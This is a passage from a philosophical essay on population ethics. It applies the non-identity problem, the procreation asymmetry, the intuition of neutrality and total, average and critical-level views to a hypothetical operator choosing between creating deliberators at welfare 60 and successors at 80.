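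Parfit replies that it's wrong to make things go much worse when you could avoid this without making anyone worse off, violating anyone's rights or doing anything else objectionable. The operator is in this position because the ten-billion case assumes that all the outcomes take the same resources, so she can't say that creating the better-off people would have been too great a sacrifice.

Boonin admits that his view is harder to accept in other cases. Suppose we choose a cheap energy policy, and in 500 years it leaks toxic waste that kills tens of thousands of people who wouldn't have existed under a safer policy. If an act can't be wrong unless it is worse for someone, our choice wasn't wrong. In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg argues that Boonin's reasoning also permits creating someone whose life isn't worth living instead of a different person whose life would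 be very good, which few people who excuse Wilma would accept.

### Defining harm without a comparison

Perhaps the non-identity argument is wrong to assume that an act harms someone only if it makes them worse off. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) argues that an act harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they wouldn't have existed otherwise. A surgeon who removes your appendix harms you by cutting you open, but the harm is justified because you would have suffered worse and died without the operation. A policy that lets radioactive waste give future people cancer harms them too. Their lives also contain many benefits, but these don't justify the harm, because a safer policy would have given similar benefits to other people without the cancer.

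Whether Harman's argument counts against creating the deliberators depends on why they have only 60. Suppose each of them has 75 units of good things and loses 15 to illness, while the successors are healthy. The operator can then provide similar benefits without the illness by choosing the successors, so the argument counts against creating the deliberators. But if the deliberators are healthy and have less music and friendship than the successors, creating them harms nobody, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the successors. Harman suggests comparing a person's state with a healthy bodily state for a member of their species, including a normal lifespan. It isn't clear what that would mean for people who have never had bodies.

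In either version, declining to create the deliberators harms none of them. It may still forgo a good, because Harman thinks we have some reason to do things that would benefit people who would otherwise never exist. In a later paper, *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman says the hard cases are those in which someone is deciding whether to procreate at all, because not acting would then benefit nobody. Choosing between "both" and "successors only" is such a case, because if the operator leaves the deliberators' places empty, nobody gets similar benefits without the illness.

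Seana Shiffrin also defines harm without comparing outcomes. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* considers Jimmy, who has a painful and untreatable condition that he couldn't have been born without, and asks whether he has suffered a harm that would entitle him to damages. In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man drops gold on an island from the air and breaks somebody's arm. The injured man ends up much richer, but Shiffrin thinks the donor still owes him compensation. In her view, you may break someone's arm to save them from something worse, but not just to make them rich. Since every life contains some suffering, her view gives us some reason to hesitate before creating anyone, including the successors.

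Boonin objects to a different harm-based account, Molly Gardner's, on which a condition harms you if you would be better off existing without it. Pebbles's blindness then harms her, but Boonin points out that being mortal and being born without X-ray vision would also harm everybody. In the ten-billion case, a deliberator would be harmed because she could in principle have had 80, and a successor because he could in principle have had 100.

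Parfit's main objection applies to all these accounts. Sarah knows that any child she has will die at 40 but will have a good life until then. Clare could have a child who will die at 40, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to 80. Most people think Sarah may have a child but Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. The difference must be the other child Clare could have had, and an account that considers only what she did to her actual child leaves that out.

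Hare's suggestion that we think of "our first child" as whichever child comes first does take the other child into account. He supports it with the example of Tess, who regulates car safety. Because of her new rules, Jill has a minor accident instead of Jack having a serious one, so Tess has made things better for "the accident victim" but worse for Jill. Boonin answers that Tess has a duty to whoever the accident victim turns out to be because she accepted that duty with the job. If everyone with a special role had such a duty, a doctor opening a practice ought to choose the healthiest patients she could find, so that "her patients" would be as well off as possible. Similarly, if someone hired the operator to make "the people of the future" as well off as she could, she would have a duty to choose the successors because she had agreed to it.

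### Benefits without a comparison

Parfit's own solution, from 2017, treats benefits the way Harman treats harms. He argued that some things are good only by comparison, as a football team is good if it beats most other teams, but that friendship and a happy life are good in themselves. Causing someone to have a happy life therefore gives them what Parfit calls an existential benefit, even though it wouldn't have been worse for them never to exist.

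Under Parfit's Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another would have, whether or not they are the same people. So creating the deliberators instead of the successors would bring a net loss, even though it would be good for every deliberator. The Weak Narrow Principle, which Parfit rejects, applies only when an outcome would be worse for people. It fails badly when a few people exist in both outcomes. In the first outcome of one of his cases, Tom has 50 years of pain and Harry has one day. In the second, Tom never exists, Harry has two days of pain and a man named Dick has one. The second outcome is worse for Harry and better for nobody, so the narrow principle counts only against the second outcome, even though it involves far less pain.

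When the number of people can vary, Parfit's principle says that an outcome is in one way better if people together benefit more, and in another way better if each person benefits more. These can conflict. Parfit finds it hard to decide whether it would be better for a certain number of people to exist at level 100 or twice as many at level 75. He is more confident that a million people at level 1,000 would be better than 100 billion at level 1, although the total benefit would be a hundred times smaller.

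"Both" provides 1,400 billion units and "successors only" provides 800 billion, so "both" is clearly better in the first respect. Parfit applies the second part of his principle only to outcomes in which everyone is equally well off, so that part doesn't give a definite answer here. But each successor has 80 either way, so it is hard to see why adding the deliberators would be worse. On this view, leaving their places empty is probably a net loss and certainly a forgone good, but still not a personal loss.

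### Judging the outcome instead of what it does to anyone

Q reaches the same verdict as the Wide Principle when there is room for only 10 billion people. Unlike the Wide Principle, Q is impersonal, so it compares how well off people are without claiming that existence benefits them. Parfit came to think proposing Q had been a bad mistake, because many people believe that morality about well-being should be about what is good or bad for people. Harman similarly objects that an impersonal principle gives the wrong reason for condemning the waste policy. We object to the policy because it gives people cancer, not just because a world with less cancer is better.

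The choice between the two explanations matters less for the deliberators than for the victims of pollution. Nobody is ill in the ten-billion case, and the only thing wrong with choosing people at 60 is that other people could have had 80. An impersonal principle seems to explain that well.

*My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT 2024), an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, describes an argument by his colleague Tomi Francis that also supports Q's verdict, without assuming it. Adam already exists, and we can give Adam 99 and create Eve at 100, give Adam 100 and create Eve at 99, or give Adam 99 and create Steve at 1. The two outcomes with Eve are equally good, because they differ only in who gets 99 and who gets 100. The outcome in which Adam has 100 is better than the one with Steve, because it's better for Adam and Eve is much better off than Steve. It follows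 that creating Eve at 100 is better than creating Steve at 1, even though Adam has 99 either way. Someone who thinks that replacing Steve with Eve makes no difference could still accept each step, because the outcome compared directly with Steve's gives Adam an extra unit.

### Why more people need not be better

If the non-identity problem shows that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, then we can't conclude that nothing is lost just because no deliberator is worse off. But this doesn't show that the world is worse without the deliberators. A restaurant with room for ten guests should serve them good food rather than bad, whoever they turn out to be, but it doesn't follow that the restaurant should add ten more tables.

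Most people's reactions to Sarah and Clare fit this pattern. They think Clare should have the child with the longer life if she is going to have one, but they don't think Sarah has to have a child at all. Q doesn't cover adding people either. To show that "both" is better than "successors only", you need a further premise, such as Parfit's claim that greater total benefits make an outcome better in one way.

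Francis also has an argument for this, which Thornley describes too. A hundred people exist, and we have three options. We can create nobody and leave the hundred at a welfare of 40, create 10 billion more people and give everyone 41, or create the 10 billion at 100 and leave the hundred at 40. Creating the 10 billion at 41 seems better than creating nobody, because the hundred gain and everyone has a good life. Creating them at 100 instead seems better still, because the 10 billion gain a great deal and the hundred lose one unit each. So creating the 10 billion at 100 is better than creating nobody, even though the hundred have 40 in both cases.

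One reply is that creating people at welfare level 41 is better than creating nobody only if there are no other options. If they could have had 100, giving them 41 is unfair. Thornley doesn't find this convincing, since they would have as much as everyone else. His objection is fairly good, but someone who already doubted that new lives make the world better may rather accept a slightly odd result here than give up that doubt.

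### Thornley's dilemma

In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley (2024) argues against every view on which we're permitted but not required to create people with good lives when all else is equal. He divides these views by how they treat a choice between creating Amy with wellbeing 1 and creating Bobby with wellbeing 100. Narrow views permit us to create either person, while wide views require us to create Bobby.

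Suppose we add an option to create both of them at 10. Thornley argues that a defender of a narrow view now has to accept something implausible:

- If we may still create Amy alone at 1, we may choose this over an option that is better for her, gives Bobby a good life and treats them equally.
- If we may create both at 10, we may deprive Bobby of 90 units in order to give Amy a mediocre life.
- If we may create only Bobby at 100, the new option has made it wrong to create Amy alone, even though it would be wrong to choose the new option itself.

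Thornley compares the last result to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry. When the waiter said there was cherry pie too, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

The joke works for pie but is less damaging to a narrow view. When the third option appears, Amy could have had 10 instead of 1, so creating her at 1 is now worse for her than something else we could do. Adding cherry pie to the menu gives no comparable reason against choosing apple. Harney's idea that gains and losses count relative to every available option would support this answer, because it allows an extra option to change which acts are permissible.

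Wide views have a different problem, which is that their verdict can depend on whether two choices are linked. Suppose there is room for 20 billion and the operator has two levers. The left one creates the deliberators at 60, and the right one cancels the successors, who would otherwise live at 80. If she can pull each lever separately, a person-affecting view permits her to create the deliberators and, later, to cancel the successors, because she never has to create anyone. But if somebody ties the levers together, she must pull both or neither. She is then choosing between people at 60 and people at 80, and a wide view says it would be wrong to pull both.

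It seems strange that a piece of rope should matter so much. A defender of a wide view could say that pulling both levers is always wrong, even one at a time, but then what someone may do now depends on what they did before. Thornley imagines a friend who asks whether to have a child. On this view, you would have to ask about every child the friend had already had or decided not to have before answering. If the friend once passed up the chance to have a happier child, it might be wrong to have this one, even if their life would be wonderful.

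A commenter on the paper suggested that this is only bad luck if the operator didn't know about the later choice, and objected that Thornley treats Amy and Bobby as if they already existed. Thornley replied that the argument works equally well if we describe the options as combining different pairs of sperm and egg, without mentioning who will result. He added that knowing about both choices in advance doesn't help, because the second might come decades after the first and would still depend on it.

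In a companion argument, *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley considers imaginary cases in which one person divides into two. He argues that person-affecting views either face versions of the problems that trouble impersonal views or are not very person-affecting. Such divisions are rare among humans, but an operator could produce one in a few seconds by copying a deliberator.

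Lukas Gloor answered Thornley in the comments on the essay by giving up the search for a complete theory. He suggested that people who hold person-affecting views care mainly about those who exist or are sure to exist, and want only to avoid being a "jerk" towards anyone they create. On this view, people are free not to have children, but they shouldn't choose to have an unhappy child when they could have had a happier one with basically no sacrifice. An operator who agreed with Gloor could leave the deliberators uncreated even with room for 20 billion. She would have no general answer about what is best for possible people, and would have to use common sense to decide about the levers.

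## Good lives not created and bad lives avoided: the procreation asymmetry

Suppose a couple know that any child of theirs would live in constant agony. They have a strong reason, for the child's sake, not to have one. If they know instead that the child would be happy, few people think they are wrong to stay childless. These judgments illustrate what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is strong moral reason not to create a miserable life, but no moral reason to create a happy one just because it would be happy.

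Jan Narveson discussed the asymmetry in 1967 and in 1973 wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". Jeff McMahan named it in 1981. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), Frick distinguishes a version about what we have reason to do from a version about which outcomes are better. You could accept only the first if you think another happy person would improve the world but nobody has to create one. A weaker form allows some reason to create happy lives, but less than there is to avoid creating miserable ones.

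It's hard to see why the asymmetry should be true. If a possible child's misery counts against creating her, her happiness ought to count in favour. And if we should save a child's life so that she can enjoy 60 more good years, it's odd that we would have no reason to give someone good years by creating her. Even if harms generally matter more than benefits, that would explain only why a new person's happiness counts for less than her misery, not why it counts for so much less than the same happiness in someone who already exists.

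### When one deliberator in a hundred is miserable

The ten-billion case contains only good lives, so we need a variant to see how the asymmetry treats bad ones. Suppose that 1% of the deliberators would have lives at −50, because of a depression that nobody can cure, and that the rest would have 60 as before. Creating all 10 billion adds

9.9 billion × 60 = 594 billion units in good lives, and

0.1 billion × 50 = 5 billion units of misery.

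There is room for 20 billion people, and each successor would have 80 units. The table gives the value of creating each group, in billions of units, for three ways of counting new lives.

| How new lives count | Creating the deliberators | Creating the successors |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad count equally (a total view) | 594 − 5 = 589 | 800 |
| Good counts one-tenth as much as bad (a weak asymmetry) | 59.4 − 5 = 54.4 | 80 |
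| Only bad counts (a strict asymmetry) | −5 | 0 |

On the total view, leaving the deliberators out forgoes 589 billion units. On the strict asymmetry, it avoids 5 billion units of misery and forgoes nothing that anyone had reason to provide. The weak asymmetry is much closer to the total view than it sounds, because the misery outweighs the good only if good counts less than about 1/119 as much as bad. Having very little reason to create a happy life can therefore lead to a very different conclusion than having no reason.

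The strict asymmetry gives no reason to create the successors either. Even if the deliberators spent a thousand years deciding which happy people should exist, creating nobody would be just as good as far as those people's welfare is concerned. If even one successor in a million has a life at −50, there will be 10,000 miserable people, whose lives count 500,000 units against creating the successors, while the happy lives count for nothing in favour. Almost any population of billions would include some people like that, so the strict asymmetry on its own seems to favour an empty world.

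Pummer avoids this in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* by distinguishing reasons that require an act from reasons that only permit it. The suffering in a new life can require us not to create it. The happiness can make creating the life permissible, but can't require it. The 594 billion units could then justify the 5 billion, and the operator would be free to create the deliberators or not. Every child has some chance of an awful life, and many parents seem to think the likely happiness makes that risk acceptable without obliging them to take it.

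### Promises and oxygen masks

Frick thinks the asymmetry is puzzling only if we treat welfare as something to promote, so that we want as much of it as possible. Creating a happy person and making an existing person happier would then be two ways of doing the same thing. But we don't treat other values like this. Justice matters, yet nobody thinks we should create more people so that they can treat one another justly.

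His main comparison is with promises. If you know you can't walk my dog tomorrow, you have a reason not to promise that you will, but knowing that you can isn't a reason to promise. Prudence sometimes works the same way. A climber without an oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Everest, but owning a mask is no reason to climb it.

Frick argues for the claim about happy lives in five steps, which we can apply to a deliberator who would have had 60:

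1. A person's welfare matters only because the person matters.
2. A person matters because of properties she has, such as being able to choose her own ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So if the deliberator never exists, it isn't a moral concern that she isn't happy.
5. If her happiness had been a reason to create her, failing to create her would be a moral concern, so it wasn't a reason.

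He explains the claim about miserable lives with a conditional reason. The operator has a reason to make sure that, if she creates a person, that person's life is worth living. She can comply by giving the person a good life or by creating nobody. If a deliberator would be incurably depressed, the operator can comply only by not creating her. If a deliberator would have 60, the operator complies either way, so she has no reason to prefer creating her. Once a deliberator exists, the operator can comply only by making sure that the deliberator's life goes well.

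The account also gives a plausible answer to the non-identity problem. Frick adds that if we are going to create somebody, we have reason to choose the person whose life would go better. The operator should therefore prefer the successors to the deliberators if there is room for only one group. She has no reason to create either group rather than nobody, and no reason to add the deliberators when there is room for both.

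Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticize this account but consider it more plausible than its predecessors. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that Frick confuses two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern people. Whether we should value happiness for people's sake does seem to be a separate question from whether we should want there to be more happy people. You could answer yes to both, and want a deliberator to exist because her life would be good for her.

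The fifth step is the weakest, even if nobody suffers a misfortune when the deliberator never exists. We have a reason not to create a miserable person, which comes from the life he would have had, although nobody enjoys any relief when he never exists. The reason to create a happy person could likewise come from the life she would have had. To rule this out, Frick needs happy lives to be like kept promises, but they differ in an important way, since plenty of people are glad to be alive and hardly anyone is glad that the world contains so many kept promises.

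### Whose losses count

Melinda Roberts's defence, called variabilism, holds that everyone matters morally, including people who never exist, but that only some of their losses do. A person has a loss whenever somebody could have given her more welfare than they did. That loss counts morally if and only if she exists in the outcome where she has it. Roberts also assumes that never existing can be a loss for someone, which many philosophers deny.

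A loss counts morally only if the person who suffers it exists in the outcome where she suffers it, and a gain matters only when it prevents a loss that counts. A deliberator whose life has a value of −50 loses 50 units by existing, and that loss counts. If nobody creates a deliberator whose life would have had a value of 60, she loses 60 units, but that loss doesn't count because she never exists in that outcome.

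Frick asks why gains to existing people shouldn't matter in their own right. In a passage he quotes, Roberts answers that the aim was to find a consistent principle that includes both parts of the asymmetry, and that counting such gains would defeat that aim. This is a reasonable way to show that the asymmetry is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that it is true. Variabilism also gives the operator no reason to choose the successors over the deliberators. If she creates the deliberators, the successors lose 80 units each, but only in an outcome where they don't exist, and no deliberator loses anything. Variabilism would equally permit her to create people at 1.

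Actualism, which counts only the people who actually exist, seems to explain the asymmetry more easily. If you create a miserable child, his misery counts against creating him, whereas if you don't create a happy child, there is nobody whose interests you neglected. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, show that this explanation fails when there is a third option. In their example, Wilma has a genetic disease that, untreated, would make any child of hers miserable, though she would still be happier with a child than without one. Treatment would let her have a happy child, Pebbles, but would be a heavy burden on her.

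| What Wilma does | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Has no child | 10 | – |
| Has a child without treatment | 12 | −1 |
| Has the treatment, then a child | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only one who counts. She has 10 and could have had 12, so she has acted wrongly. If she has a miserable child, Pebbles counts too, and their total of 11 is less than the 12 they could have had, so she has also acted wrongly. She can avoid acting wrongly only by having the treatment, which means giving up 8 units to create a happy child. Spencer's more stable version of actualism has the same result.

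Nobody drawn to the asymmetry would accept this. It would mean Wilma loses her freedom to stay childless because she has the option of doing something wrong. Frick's conditional reason doesn't have this problem, because Wilma complies with it by having no child.

### Benatar's stronger claim

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues from a related asymmetry that coming into existence is always a harm.

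| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Bad | Good, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| **Pleasure** | Good | Not bad, because nobody is deprived of it |

Suppose a successor's 80 units are 90 units of good minus 10 of bad. Benatar holds that if the successor never exists, the absence of the 10 bad units is good and the absence of the 90 good ones isn't bad, so never existing has an advantage over this life and no disadvantage. The strict asymmetry implies only that the operator has no reason to create successors whose lives are good overall, while Benatar's view implies that she has a reason not to create them, unless their lives contain nothing bad.

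*Benatar and Beyond* (2023) accepts the asymmetry but denies that never existing is therefore better. That conclusion does seem to need more support than the table provides. It may not be bad that nobody enjoys the 90 units, but it would be good if somebody did, and good is ordinarily better than not bad.

Benatar replies with an analogy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill and lacks the ability to recover quickly. The ability is good for Sick but gives him no advantage over Healthy, because its only use is to shorten illnesses. People enjoy friendship and music for their own sake, not only as a cure for loneliness or boredom, so the analogy doesn't fit them.

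A more moderate claim is that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life isn't better for her. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, starts with a similar asymmetry about early death and explains how the claim could be true if some goods are conditional. This view could support the strict asymmetry without making every pinprick a reason not to create a successor.

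### The apple and the distant colony

Chappell (2016) argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that the asymmetry seems like common sense only because people confuse it with a fact about the burden of having children. Pregnancy alone is arguably a greater sacrifice than donating a kidney, so requiring it would be far too demanding. That doesn't mean a happy new life has no value. Most people deny that we must give everything we can to the global poor, but they don't conclude that the welfare of the poor is unimportant. Not having a child who would be miserable, by contrast, usually takes little sacrifice, since no decent person wants to have such a child.

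Chappell tests this explanation with a case in which letting good lives come into existence requires no sacrifice. You learn that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, unreachable place unless you pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have a reason not to eat the apple, and that eating it would probably be wrong.

The operator is more like the person with the apple than like a couple deciding whether to have a child. She won't have to carry or raise anyone, and creating the deliberators requires no extra sacrifice from her. If there is room for 20 billion people and Chappell is right, she can't excuse leaving the deliberators out by saying that creating them would be too much to ask of her.

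The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* addresses Chappell's premise that it is good in itself for very good lives to come into existence. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry as a claim about better and worse outcomes will deny this. But Chappell can reply that the apple case is evidence for the premise, because many people with no theory about new lives would leave the apple on the tree.

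The example may be persuasive partly because people often want there to be a flourishing society somewhere, apart from their concern for the colonists' welfare. They want this much as they want humanity to survive, and Frick argues that someone who accepts the asymmetry can share that concern. It matters most when the realm would otherwise be empty, and less when the deliberators would join a world that already has 10 billion happy successors. Chappell himself suggests that creating additional people is better the fewer there already are. The apple case would probably be less persuasive if the distant realm already had a large and happy population, though eating the apple would still be a little shocking.

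Roberts thinks we must help Ann, an existing person whose welfare is near zero, rather than create Ben, who need never exist. Chappell agrees that we should improve Ann's life rather than create Ben with the same amount of welfare. But he thinks we can explain this by giving priority to the badly off, or extra weight to people who will exist whatever we do. On either explanation, Ben's happiness still counts for something. Chappell finds it less clear that we should help Annabelle, who already has an excellent life, rather than create Ben. Before the operator has run anyone, the deliberators and the successors are all in Ben's position, so if a new life counts for less than an existing one, that applies equally to both groups.

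### Creating people who might be miserable

So far the operator has known that 100 million deliberators will be miserable. Suppose instead that she knows only that each of them has a 1% chance of a life at −50 and a 99% chance of a life at 60, and that these risks are independent. Each deliberator can expect

0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 50 = 58.9 units,

which looks like a good life. If the operator applies the strict asymmetry to these expectations, she has nothing against creating anyone. But with 10 billion people, she can be almost certain that very close to 100 million of them will be miserable. If she applies the asymmetry to the lives they will actually have, she counts about 5 billion units against creating them and nothing in favour. On a total view, the order doesn't matter, since she expects 589 billion units either way.

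Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, tries to combine the asymmetry with a plausible theory of choice under uncertainty, and knows of no earlier theory that does so in detail. Thomas's principles reduce a complicated choice to a simple one that involves either no uncertainty or only one person. This would help the operator judge consistently. Many people think a couple may have a child who has a 1% chance of a terrible life, but the same people may object to creating 10 billion people if 100 million of them would be miserable. If the choice about 10 billion people reduces to a choice about one, they have to explain how they can hold both opinions or give one up.

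Thomas also addresses theories whose pairwise comparisons go in a circle, as in Parfit's case of Tom, Dick and Harry. Thomas adapts a method from voting theory. If A beats B and B beats C, then A has a chain of wins over C, and the chain is as strong as its narrowest win. An option is acceptable if its strongest chain against each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain against it. In Parfit's case, every win is by 20 years, so all the chains are equally strong and we may choose any of the three outcomes.

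The asymmetry matters most for choices about the very long run. Thomas compares a future with 10²⁰ flourishing people to one with none. On a total view, a one-in-a-billion chance of the good future is worth 10¹¹ flourishing lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today. Under the asymmetry, if these two futures are the only options, we may choose the empty one, at least as far as welfare is concerned. Thomas allows that there may be other reasons to want humanity to continue, but they wouldn't necessarily justify sacrifices as large as the total view requires.

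### Is it neutral to add good lives?

When governments make roads safer, the people they save go on to have children and grandchildren. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) points out that these descendants will have far more welfare between them than the people who were saved. Yet he knows of no economist who counts this welfare when valuing road safety. Most people would leave it out too, because they think that adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself if that person's life falls within a wide range between wretched and superb. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He shares it, but argues that it can't be right as a claim about which outcomes are better.

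If "neutral" means "exactly as good as adding nobody", then adding a person can be neutral at no more than one level of wellbeing. Suppose adding the deliberators at 60 and adding the same people at 50 were both neutral. Each would be exactly as good as leaving them out, so the two would be exactly as good as each other. But adding them at 60 is plainly better, because every deliberator gains 10 units and nobody loses anything.

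The usual reply is that the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, and these options were plausibly incomparable. Incomparability avoids the contradiction because adding the deliberators at 60 can be better than adding them at 50, even if neither is better or worse than adding nobody.

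Broome thinks this leads to a more serious problem when adding people also affects existing people. Suppose that welfare levels of 50 and 60 are both in the neutral range, and that giving the deliberators lives at 60 instead of 50 would lower each successor's welfare by 5 units.

| Outcome | 10 billion successors | 10 billion deliberators |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | – |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 75 | 60 |

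B is not worse than A, because it only adds people in the neutral range. C is better than B, because the deliberators gain twice as much as the successors lose and the result is more equal. So C can't be worse than A, because then A would also be better than B. But compared with A, C takes 50 billion units from the successors and adds some people whose existence is supposed to be neutral. A bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because adding the neutral lives keeps the harm to the successors from making C worse than A.

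Greedy neutrality can cancel out benefits too. Suppose a life at 70 is also in the neutral range, and the deliberators' company would raise each successor from 80 to 81. Giving the successors 80 and the deliberators 70 is no better than leaving the deliberators out, but it is better than giving the successors 81 and the deliberators 60. So the outcome with 81 and 60 can't be better than leaving the deliberators out, even though every successor gains from it and every deliberator has a good life.

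Broome finds greedy neutrality absurd when he applies it to global warming, which will kill huge numbers of people and also change the size of the population for as long as there are people. If that change is greedily neutral, it could cancel out the badness of the deaths, and we couldn't conclude that global warming is bad. He therefore gives up the intuition of neutrality, at least as a claim about goodness.

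Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that "neutral" has two meanings. An addition might be neutral because it leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, in which case it couldn't cancel any gain or loss. Or it might be neutral because it makes the world neither better nor worse. Incomparable additions are neutral only in the second sense, so there is no reason to expect that they can't cancel gains or losses. The reply is correct, but it gives up much of what made the intuition attractive. An operator who thought she could consider only how the successors fare would now have to consider the missing deliberators too.

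Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's own view has a similar result. Broome thinks there is exactly one neutral level but that its location is vague. If the level is 50, adding each deliberator at 60 is worth 10 units, which more than makes up for a successor's loss of 5. If the level is 60, adding a deliberator at 60 is worth nothing and the loss remains. As long as it's unsettled which of these is the neutral level, it's also unsettled whether C is better or worse than A.

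Broome had two other objections. He argued that the edges of a neutral range must be vague, and that this would leave no lives definitely inside it. His argument assumes that if it's unclear whether A is better than B, it must also be unclear whether B is better than A. Rabinowicz answers with an example from the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which two philosophers are equally good except that one speaks better. If it's unclear whether speaking well counts toward being a good philosopher, it's unclear whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but it's clear that her colleague isn't.

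Broome also asked why adding a person should be incomparable with not adding her, when the choice involves no clash of values like the one Sartre's student faced. Rabinowicz analyses "better" as "what we ought to prefer", so neither of two outcomes is better if it's permissible to prefer either one. If adding the deliberators is neutral, then one reasonable person may prefer a world that includes them and another a world that doesn't. Most people take that attitude to other people's decisions about having children.

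Broome suggests that the intuition may still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple could make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one. If the same is true of the operator, the 589 billion units would be a net loss that she had no duty to prevent. But the couple can justify their choice by what they would have to give up to raise a child, and an operator who only has to press a button would need some other reason.

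## Adding up the value forgone: impersonal theories

If adding good lives isn't neutral, the operator needs a way to work out how much the missing deliberators are worth. Impersonal theories provide one, because their rankings don't depend on who the people in an outcome are. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the main proposals and finds a serious objection to every one of them. Three are simple enough to apply directly to the ten-billion case. If *n* people live in an outcome and their average welfare is *w*, the value of the outcome is

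- *n* × *w* on the total view,
- *w* on the average view, and
- *n* × (*w* − *c*) on a critical-level view.

The constant *c* is the critical level, which a life's welfare must exceed for adding that life to make the world better. Adding a life with welfare between zero and *c* makes the world worse, even though that life is good for the person who lives it. If *c* is zero, the critical-level view is the same as the total view.

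| Outcome | Total view (billions of units) | Average view | Critical level of 70 (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors only | 800 | 80 | 100 |
| Deliberators only | 600 | 60 | −100 |
| Both | 1,400 | 70 | 0 |

If there is room for only one group, the successors are the better choice on all three views, and the deliberators are at most a forgone good. If there is room for both, the three views give different results. On the total view, leaving the deliberators out is a net loss of 600 billion units. On the average view, leaving them out keeps the average at 80 rather than lowering it to 70. On the critical-level view, with the level set at 70, leaving them out improves the outcome by 100 billion units.

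A critical level of 70 is very demanding, since it means that adding a life as good as a deliberator's makes the world worse. If the critical level is *c*, adding the deliberators changes the value by 10 × (60 − *c*) billion units, so leaving them out is a net loss whenever *c* is below 60. At a level of 20, for example, the loss is 400 billion units.

The table's result for the average view depends on leaving out everyone who lived before the operator made her choice. Greaves explains that these theories compare whole histories, including everyone who ever lives. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of 30. Creating only the successors raises the average for all of history to about 34.5, and creating both groups raises it to about 36.7. Leaving the deliberators out is then a net loss on the average view too. The average view therefore makes the verdict depend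 on the welfare of people who died long ago, such as the ancient Egyptians, which is hard to believe.

### When the same resources support more deliberators

The ten-billion case assumes that a deliberator and a successor need the same resources. Suppose instead that deliberators need fewer, so that the operator can create either 10 billion successors at 80 units each or 15 billion deliberators at 60. The deliberators' total is now 900 billion units, compared with 800 billion for the successors. On the total view, choosing the successors therefore brings a net loss of 100 billion units, even though there is room for only one group.

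The average view still favours the successors, by 80 to 60. A critical-level view with the level set at 70 also favours them, by 100 billion to −150 billion. It favours the deliberators only if the level is below 20, because it subtracts the level once for each person and there are 5 billion more deliberators.

On the total view, the best use of limited resources is whatever yields the most welfare per unit. Creating deliberators becomes the better outcome once the resources for 10 billion successors would support more than about 13.3 billion deliberators. An engineer who cut the resources needed to run a deliberator by a third could therefore change which outcome is best without improving anyone's life.

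The same reasoning can count against the deliberators when there is plenty of room. An operator with room for 20 billion people might fill every place with people like the successors, for a total of 1,600 billion units instead of the 1,400 billion in "both". So on the total view, the loss of 600 billion comes from leaving 10 billion places empty, and other people with good lives could make up for it. Someone who regrets the absence of the deliberators in particular needs a different theory.

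### Barely good lives and miserable ones

The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The total view implies that, however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. The successors' 800 billion units are worth less than 801 billion people at a welfare of 1, whose lives might consist of potatoes and piped music. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2025) illustrates the problem with smaller numbers, comparing 10 people at a welfare of 10 with 101 people at 1.

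Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox leads to the same conclusion without assuming the total view. It starts with the 10 billion successors at 80 and makes two changes, each of which looks like an improvement. The first raises the successors to 81 and adds 990 billion people at 1, whose lives are worth living. The second gives all 1 trillion people 2 each, which raises the total from 1,800 billion to 2,000 billion units and removes an enormous inequality. If both changes are improvements, a population of 1 trillion at 2 is better than one of 10 billion at 80.

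The first step makes things worse on both the average view and a critical-level view with the level set at 70. But rejecting that step creates another problem. Suppose the successors already exist and the operator has to add one of two groups. Adding the 10 billion deliberators at 60 lowers the average to 70, while adding 1 billion miserable people at −20 lowers it only to about 70.9. With a critical level of 70, the deliberators subtract 100 billion units and the miserable people subtract only 90 billion. On both views, it's better to add the miserable people. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the sadistic conclusion.

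Critical-level views also have a stronger version of it. With a critical level of 70, a world of 10 billion people at −50 has a value of −1,200 billion units. A world of 121 billion people at 60 has a value of −1,210 billion, so this second world is worse, even though everyone in it has a life as good as a deliberator's.

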